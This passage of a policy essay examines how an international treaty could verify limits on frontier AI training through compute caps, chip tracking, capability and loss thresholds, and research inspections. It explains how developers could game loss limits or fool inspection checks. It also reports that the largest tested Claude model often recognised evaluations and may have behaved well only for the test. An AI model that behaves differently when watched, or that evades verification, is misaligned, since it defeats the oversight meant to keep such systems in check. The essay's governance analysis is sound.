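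The more serious difficulty is finding hidden chips. At the drafters' rate of 10²² operations a week for 16 H100s, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 12,300 H100s for three months. If the cap fell sixfold a year, the smallest forbidden three-month run would occupy about 2,050 chips after one year and only about 340 after two.

Within two months, the smallest forbidden run would need fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites may miss data centres below that size. Other sources help, but they also leave gaps. Epoch AI, a research institute, has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It has used public sources to locate only 15 per cent of the chips, although it searched only for large facilities.

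Inspectors could monitor chips they already knew about much more easily. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that monitoring works chip by chip, so a lower threshold makes it more expensive but not impossible. Newly made chips are also fairly easy to follow, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. If governments began tracking every new chip early, they would have to search only for those sold before the agreement. They therefore have good reason to start counting chips well before lowering the cap, since nobody can reconstruct the record later.

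A falling cap would also reach more and more people. David Sacks, a technology investor, objected in October 2026 that even a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ would eventually catch start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules that apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending. Exempting small developers makes sense for safety duties, but it would defeat the purpose of a ban, because a small laboratory's model can be just as dangerous as a large one's.

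The draft agreement avoids some of this problem by setting low initial thresholds. It would ban training runs like those behind two existing models, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ operations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). But if algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁴ in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues therefore allow the thresholds to change after the agreement takes effect, and they do not rely on thresholds alone.

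### Limits on measured capability

Governments could instead limit what a model can do, regardless of how much computing was used to train it. Anthropic suggests moving to a capability threshold over time. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining comes before reinforcement learning, so a company could measure loss after the first stage and stop before the second. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models.

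Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds later. The Chinese account gives figures for four OpenAI models, along with their scores on Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

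A limit that forbade any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) uses the same comparison and argues that people should watch how much AI research is done by AI systems, and how well humans can monitor those systems, at least as closely as they watch performance.

Loss would also be easy to manipulate. A developer could end pretraining differently so that the loss looked worse but the finished model was just as good. Customers do not choose models by their loss, so the company would lose almost no sales. To lower its score on a broad capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), companies also measure loss on different data, so a common limit would need a common test text, which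 the companies would have to keep out of their training data.

A limit on loss could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, an effect like the one Krause suspected in the CFE ceilings. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because intensive reinforcement learning can magnify a mistake in how a developer rewards a model. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent Claude models, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, which suggests that stronger pretrained models may be easier to train to behave well. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. The largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only for the test.

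An inspector could check a capability limit by testing the finished model. Baker and colleagues say the inspector must first confirm that the company actually trained and uses that model, and that no other is running on undeclared chips. Testing only before public release could also miss a stronger model that the company already uses internally. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic was using an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on its index, against 179.4 for its best released model.

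Even an honest test gives an uncertain result, because scores depend on the instructions and tools the model receives and on how much computing it uses for each answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A company can test a model's final capability only after training it. By then the model exists and someone can copy it, so a capability limit is better suited to controlling a model's use than to preventing its creation. Tests at intervals during training would give more warning if progress between them was not too fast.

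### Limits on research and techniques

Scher and colleagues would also restrict the research that raises efficiency. Their draft agreement prohibits work on AI algorithms that advances towards superintelligence, and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely largely on interviews and whistleblowers, because a researcher can develop a new idea with a few chips or none. Power meters and devices on network cables, meant for clusters of thousands of chips, would reveal very little of this work.

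Interviews and whistleblower protections need little new technology, so governments could introduce them quickly. Their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were. A project with hundreds of engineers is hard to keep secret, but five researchers with a promising idea might keep it secret for years. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the draft agreement and the one by Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring where AI researchers work.

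A list of approved techniques would give inspectors something more definite to check. Under the draft, developers already need approval for training runs in the monitored range, and the authority could approve only those that used listed methods. Inspectors would then examine the training code and repeat part of the run on computers that both sides trusted, to see whether it gave the declared result. Baker and colleagues warn that researchers still have to find reliable ways to spot code and data designed to fool such a check. The authority would also have to decide whether each of the many small changes developers make was a new technique.

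Inspecting research would expose valuable secrets. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. Anthropic gave METR internal evidence but redacted most of what METR found most informative from the public report, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) still gives its main conclusions, describes what is missing, and says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had admitted METR voluntarily. An American laboratory would have far more to lose by admitting a Chinese inspector who understood its methods well enough to judge whether they broke the rules, and a Chinese laboratory would have the same worry about an American inspector.

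Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a less intrusive arrangement, in which outside evaluators work inside the company and report on how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its computing. These transparency measures would not limit research by themselves. But an evaluator can partly check the division of computing against the chips' records, and a sudden shift towards experiments could prompt questions.

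Krause thought limits on research into military technology would be virtually impossible to implement, but saw more hope in banning tests that other states could observe. The nearest equivalent to such a test in AI is a large training run. If a new technique works only at large scale, its developers must eventually try it on a large cluster, where inspectors have a fair chance of noticing. Inspectors will probably have to rely on someone telling them about a technique that works on 16 chips.
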